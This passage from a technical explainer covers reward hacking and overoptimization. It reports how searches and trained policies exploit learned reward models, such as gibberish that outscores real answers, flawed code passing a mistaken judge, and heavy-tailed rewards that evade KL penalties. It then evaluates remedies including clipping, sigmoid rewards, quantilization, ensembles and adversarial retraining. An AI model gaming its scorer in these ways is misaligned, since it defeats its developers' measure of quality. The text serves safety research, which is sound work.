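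Gozel also tried to make the learned judge behave more like an exact check by having it solve the task first and having the search compare each program with that solution. On the interval task, where the judge's solution was correct, no high-scoring program failed the hidden tests. On the duration task, the judge's solution wrongly accepted malformed input, and the number of high-scoring programs that failed the hidden tests rose from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. One run recovered almost completely. The other ended with a score of 0.99 and a true correctness of 0.667, the same correctness as the judge's own solution.

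## Clipping, saturation and other ways to make the score stop rising

A developer who cannot replace a learned score with an exact check can still change how a search uses the score. The simplest changes limit the score, either by replacing any value above a cap with the cap or by squeezing all values into a fixed range. Other remedies subtract a penalty or correct the reward model. Some of these methods slow policy training considerably but have no effect on a hill climber.

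### Squashing and clipping

Squashing passes each score through a function that always rises but levels off, such as the sigmoid σ or tanh. Clipping lowers every score above a cap to the cap and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows both applied to two averages from the gibberish experiments on the Llama-based Skywork model.

| Treatment | GPT-5 answers | Gibberish from search B |
|---|---|---|
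| Raw score r | 17.5 | 43.8 |
| Squashed, σ((r − 17.5)/5) | 0.50 | 0.995 |
| Clipped, min(r, 17.5) | 17.5 | 17.5 |

Hill climbing depends only on whether a neighbour scores higher. Squashing preserves the order of the scores, so uphill steps and peaks stay the same. Steepest ascent and best-of-n sampling also depend only on that order, so they pick the same texts. Squashing shrinks a gap of 26.3 points to 0.495, but the gibberish still scores higher.

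Rounding creates an exception, because it can make a squashed score act like a capped one, with a cap that depends on the number format. In the 16-bit format that Skywork's loading code uses, neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 1/256 apart, so a climber that starts at a squashed score of 0.5 can accept at most 128 improvements. Every raw score above about 48.7 gives a squashed score that rounds to exactly 1. Without the division by 5, this happens above about 23.7.

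Clipping the score at 17.5 makes every text that reaches the cap a peak, because no neighbour can score higher. These texts form one or more plateaus. A climber that accepts only improvements stops at the first capped text it reaches. A climber that also accepts ties can keep moving across the plateau, but the score does not keep it near good answers.

### Why squashing matters in policy training

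Policy training uses average scores, so it matters how far apart two scores are as well as which is higher. Suppose one policy always writes answers that score 17.5. Nine times in ten, another policy writes slightly worse answers that score 15.5, and the rest of the time it writes gibberish that scores 43.8. The second policy has the higher average raw score, 18.3 against 17.5. After squashing, the first policy has the higher average, 0.50 against 0.46.

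Squashing also changes how the score trades off against a KL penalty. Under a penalty with coefficient β, the ideal policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales. Suppose the original model writes the gibberish once in a trillion tries and otherwise writes answers that score 17.5. With raw scores and β = 1, the odds of gibberish rise by a factor of 2.6 × 10^11, so the ideal policy writes it about 21% of the time.

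The squashed score rises one twentieth as fast as the raw score near 17.5, so a fair comparison uses β = 0.05. The gibberish then becomes about 20,000 times as likely, and the policy writes it about once in 50 million tries. No score could raise an output's relative probability by more than a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

This protection requires squashing each score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead squashes the policy's average score and then subtracts the KL divergence. If the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach a very high average by writing an extremely overrated output on rare occasions and otherwise behaving like the original model. It then gets nearly all the available reward with almost no KL divergence, but its true quality is about the same as before training.

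### What a cap leaves open

Raw scores don't help a developer much in choosing a cap, because a score has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt. The figure of 17.5 is an average over 100 prompts. If good answers score 10 on one prompt and 25 on another, a cap of 17.5 lets the search climb 7.5 points past the good answers on the first prompt and stops it before it reaches them on the second. A developer can instead score a reference answer to each prompt and set the cap relative to that score.

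The best level also depends on where the scorer's errors lie. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer is exact when quality is below −1 or above 1, and in between it adds a random error with mean 0. This example sets the error's standard deviation to 2. If a system returns a random output among those whose scores reach a threshold, the average quality is as follows.

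| Threshold | Average quality of outputs that reach it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

A higher threshold is better up to about 1 and then worse, although the scorer's errors average zero at every level of quality. Truly excellent outputs are so rare that most outputs above 4 are mediocre ones with a large error. At very high thresholds the average slowly climbs towards 1, because the better mediocre outputs need smaller errors to pass. (Kwa and colleagues give a limit of 0, which overlooks this effect.)

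Bad outputs can also reach the cap. In their survey, Wang and colleagues write that reward signals compress many qualities into one number, so quite different outputs can get the same score. They give the example of a flawed scorer that rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. A cap creates more ties. Each of the 800 gibberish outputs from search B outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, so capping the score for each prompt at that of GPT-5's answer would make all 800 tie with it.

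The result of a capped climb depends on where it starts. Suppose the cap is 17.5 and each accepted edit adds half a point. A climber that starts from a decent answer with a score of 15 stops after five edits, probably with much the same answer. Search B's outputs scored an average of −18.2 before any optimization. A climber starting there would need 72 edits, and the first text to reach the cap might well still be gibberish. The cap therefore limits the damage only if the starting text already scores close to it.

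A cap can also remove differences that matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping them to a fixed range would leave the program with no reason to prepare for huge gains or losses.

### Satisficing and quantilization

The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A hill climber with a capped score does this, and so does a system that draws answers from a language model until one reaches a threshold. The sampling system stays closer to the original model. If a fraction p of the model's answers reach the threshold, sampling makes each of those answers 1/p times as likely as before. This factor is 2 on an easy prompt where half the answers pass, but a million on a prompt where one in a million passes, and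 those rare answers may pass only because of scoring errors.

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, fixes this factor in advance. A quantilizer ranks the original model's outputs by score and returns a random one from the top fraction q, weighted by how likely the original model was to write it. A practical version with q = 0.01 could draw 1,000 answers and return one of the ten highest-scoring at random.

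Within the top fraction, each output becomes 1/q times as likely, and all others become impossible. Suppose that c(x) is the harm that output x does, and that it is never negative. Then

average harm of the quantilizer ≤ (average harm of the original model) / q.

If the original model writes something dangerous once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000. This guarantee holds for any reward model, even one that gives dangerous outputs the highest scores. But the original model must be mostly safe, and the quantilizer will rarely write outputs that the original model would almost never write, including very good ones.

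Best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q gives the same guarantee, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely. If no scores tie, best-of-100 returns an answer at the 99th percentile of the original model's scores on average, compared with the 99.5th for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Best-of-100 also has a lower KL divergence from the original model, at 3.6 nats compared with 4.6.

The guarantee weakens as the search takes more steps. If each round of a rewriting loop picks at random from the better half of the new versions, ten rounds can make a sequence of rewrites up to 2^10, or about 1,000, times as likely as it would be without selection. After forty rounds the factor is about a trillion, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use. To keep a fixed limit over many steps, the developer must select less strictly in each one.

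### Training with bounded rewards

The most detailed comparison of bounded rewards comes from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. For each prompt they sampled reference answers from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They then trained the policy on

σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the proxy score of the policy's answer and r_ref that of a reference answer, averaged over ten references. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the old one. The reward starts near 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, and levels off as the policy's lead grows.

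The main experiment used a language model with two billion parameters, a reward model of the same size that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly, and about 33,000 prompts. Fu and colleagues trained the language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, for one pass through the prompts. The table shows results on two public benchmarks, judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The length-corrected win rate compares the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning. MT-Bench is graded out of 10.

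| Reward for the policy | Win rate | MT-Bench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.6 | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% | 1.3 | 3,096 |
| Standardized with the running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 | 3,183 |
| Log of a sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 | 1,556 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 with the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 | 1,159 |
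| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model, and so did one form of clipping. The clipping probably failed because its cap rose with the policy's average score, so the policy could keep earning more. In a separate test, a fixed cap of 5 on the raw score reduced overoptimization. Standardizing doesn't limit the reward, because it rescales whatever differences remain to the same size. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum shrinks later differences, because the range still includes the low scores from early training.

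Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to PPO's critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward. PPO updates the policy according to how far the actual reward differs from this prediction. The critic trains on squared errors, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training and make the updates erratic. Fu and colleagues prove that with bounded rewards the variance of what the critic must predict is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount factor. With their γ of 0.999, this limit is a million, too loose to explain much. A tighter limit is 0.25, because the sigmoid reward arrives only at the last token and lies between 0 and 1.

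The results with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt instead of using a critic, fit this explanation, because the two rewards differed less. On a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 with the raw score and to about 0.62 with the sigmoid. On a Qwen model with four billion parameters, the raw score did slightly better, at 0.84 against 0.81. Another likely reason for the smaller difference is that GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group of answers. In a group of two, squashed rewards of 0.990 and 0.995 get the same standardized values as rewards of 10 and 40, so standardizing undoes much of the squashing.

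Some of the failures with raw scores were training breakdowns, in which the proxy score itself collapsed, rather than overoptimization in the usual sense. On a model with nine billion parameters, the proxy score rose while the win rate fell, and then the score collapsed too and the win rate dropped to zero. In such cases, the sigmoid helps by making training more stable.

The sigmoid did not stop the policy at the point where the scores became unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's estimated preference agreed with the judge's verdicts at first but diverged from them once the estimate passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points over the reference. The sigmoid's slope there is still 64% of its maximum, so training still pushes the policy toward higher scores.

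The sigmoid gave developers more time to stop training before win rates fell. During a second training pass, the sigmoid policy's win rates held up, while those of the policy trained with minimum–maximum rescaling declined. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid did not make the best checkpoint much better. They also found that DPO, which uses no separate reward model, was already very effective on such data.

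When a reward combines several scores, each component may need its own limit. In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constraining training so that no component goes past the point where it stops being useful. Fu and colleagues summarize this work as limiting optimization to regions where the reward model is reliable.

### What a flat score costs

A bounded reward can also slow down useful learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own outputs. If the scores are all nearly equal, policy training has little to go on, even when the model ranks every pair correctly. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

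(variance of the scores)^(−1/3).

This holds for any measure of reward, including true quality. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum time tenfold, if nothing else changes.

Saturation reduces the variance in this way. Suppose the policy's raw scores have a standard deviation of 1. When their average equals the reference score, the sigmoid rewards have a variance of about 0.043. When the average is 6 points above the reference, the variance falls to about 0.00003, 1,500 times smaller, and the minimum time is about 11 times longer. If a hard cap is below the score of everything the policy writes, the variance is zero and the score gives no direction. Stopping there is what the developer wants if the raw score no longer tracks quality, but it wastes a chance to improve if the score is still reliable.

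Razin and colleagues tested the effect on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using another reward model as the gold scorer. They built one proxy by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. Its accuracy was perfect, as it would be for any strictly increasing function of the gold score, but its scores had little variance.

| Scorer | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
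|---|---|---|
| Squeezed gold score | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold score | 0.256 | 100% |
| Proxy trained on existing comparisons | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Proxy trained on comparisons of the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |

Training on the squeezed gold score raised true quality much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies. For roughly the first two of six passes, one of the proxies did better than the gold score itself. Across the five trained proxies and the squeezed gold score, the gain in gold score after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. These correlations come from only six scorers, one of which was built to have high accuracy and low variance. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell.

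Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Hill climbing also uses only the order. Squashing keeps that order but shrinks the gaps between scores, so it can slow policy training but has no effect on hill climbing until rounding makes neighbours' scores equal.

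### Penalties for moving away

A penalty that grows faster than the score gives the total a maximum. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. With a KL penalty, the objective is therefore about

c·d − k·d²,

where c is the slope of the proxy score and k is the penalty coefficient β. Setting the slope c − 2kd to zero puts the maximum at d = c/(2k). With c = 1.35, as for normally distributed scores in the earlier table, a coefficient of 0.27 puts it at d = 2.5. That is where the gold score was highest in the earlier best-of-n example with a = 1 and b = 0.2. A coefficient of 0.1 puts it at d = 6.75, where the gold score in that example would already be below its starting value. The proxy score can tell a developer c, but choosing k well also requires knowing a and b, which only a gold score reveals.

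Gao and colleagues trained policies with several KL penalty coefficients and found that the gold score depended only on the KL divergence reached, so the penalty acted like stopping early. At the same divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score and raised the win rate, as stopping earlier would.

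Heavy-tailed errors can make the penalty completely ineffective. In the proof by Kwa and colleagues, the policy keeps the original distribution except that it raises the probability of scores above a high level t to about 1/t. The table applies this to two score distributions, a heavy-tailed one where the probability of a score above t is t^(−3) and a light-tailed one where it is e^(−t).

| Tail | Level t | Share of outputs above t after the change | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
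|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| heavy | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5 | 0.00003 |
| light | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| light | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the scores have a heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain in score with KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, so no penalty coefficient is large enough to prevent it. If the high scores are errors, true quality doesn't improve. With a light tail, the gain requires a minimum amount of KL divergence. Capping each score prevents the heavy-tail failure, because with a cap of 64 a one-in-a-million output can add at most about 0.0001 to the average. Reward models with a final normalization layer have such a cap by construction. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured mostly looked light-tailed, so this failure may be rare at present.

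A penalty included in the score can also create peaks for a search on a single text. For example, a developer could add β times the log-probability of the text under the original model. The token sequence that Kwa and colleagues found with a token-swapping search scored about 1.9 points above an ordinary output but had a log-probability of about −1,340. With β = 0.01, the penalty would subtract 13.4 points from its score, and far less from an ordinary fluent text of the same length, which has a much higher probability. This works against gibberish, but it would subtract little for fluent edits that raise only the proxy score, such as the rewritten research papers discussed earlier.

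### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models, trained with different random seeds or data, and combines the results. An output that exploits one model's error should get ordinary scores from the others. Suppose four models score a strange text 20, 18, 19 and 43 and an ordinary answer 17, 18, 17 and 18. The strange text has the higher average, 25 against 17.5. If the combined score is instead the average minus the standard deviation, the ordinary answer wins, 17.0 to 14.6.

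Errors that the models share survive both methods. If each model's error has variance s² and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

s²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

for K models. With ρ = 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of that of a single model, and no number of models gets it below 50%. Models trained on the same comparisons will probably share a preference for longer or more confident answers, because that preference is in the data.

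*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes ensembles in earlier work as slowing reward hacking without preventing it, and Fu and colleagues note that correlated errors can persist. Both draw on studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues. Fu and colleagues also tested averaging the weights of five reward models into one, which takes less compute than an ensemble. The averaged model reached a win rate of 60.7% after one pass, but the rate declined during the second.

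In the gold-model experiment described earlier, disagreement was related to quality only where it was large. Subtracting the standard deviation therefore mostly adds noise among ordinary answers.

### Correcting the reward model

Adversarial training gives the reward model examples of its own mistakes. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* found bad answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. It paired each with a better-scoring ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary answer as preferred, without human annotation. It then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and repeated the process.

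Policies trained on the corrected reward models improved for two to three times as many steps before quality fell, but their best quality was only slightly higher. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. The remedy mostly delays overoptimization, as the sigmoid reward did. Two rounds gave nearly all the benefit. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial answers were too similar to one another. The process took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary training.

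Another approach is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. The new comparisons cover the kind of output the policy now produces, where an old reward model is least reliable. The experiment by Razin and colleagues gives some support for this. Their reward model trained on comparisons of the policy's own outputs ranked such outputs better than one trained on existing comparisons, and its scores had twice the variance.

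Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d), to estimate the benefit of such retraining. Suppose the policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round. Every round covers d/k and adds

(d/k)·(a − b·log(d/k))

to the gold score. Multiplying by k gives the total,

d·(a − b·log d + b·log k),

which is higher than for a single round by b·d·log k. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a gold score of 3.1, four rounds give 7.3 and ten rounds give 10.0. Retraining doesn't change the a term, so it doesn't help with the part of the loss that Gao and colleagues attribute to ordinary noise in the scores.

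The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, but both assumptions are doubtful over many rounds. If they always held, the highest reachable gold score would grow in proportion to k without limit, because each round could travel the ideal distance and add the same gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the result can hold only up to some maximum number of rounds and that the formula should break down at short distances. Each round needs new comparisons from people or a trusted scorer, so retraining is the only remedy here that keeps adding information about quality as the search continues.
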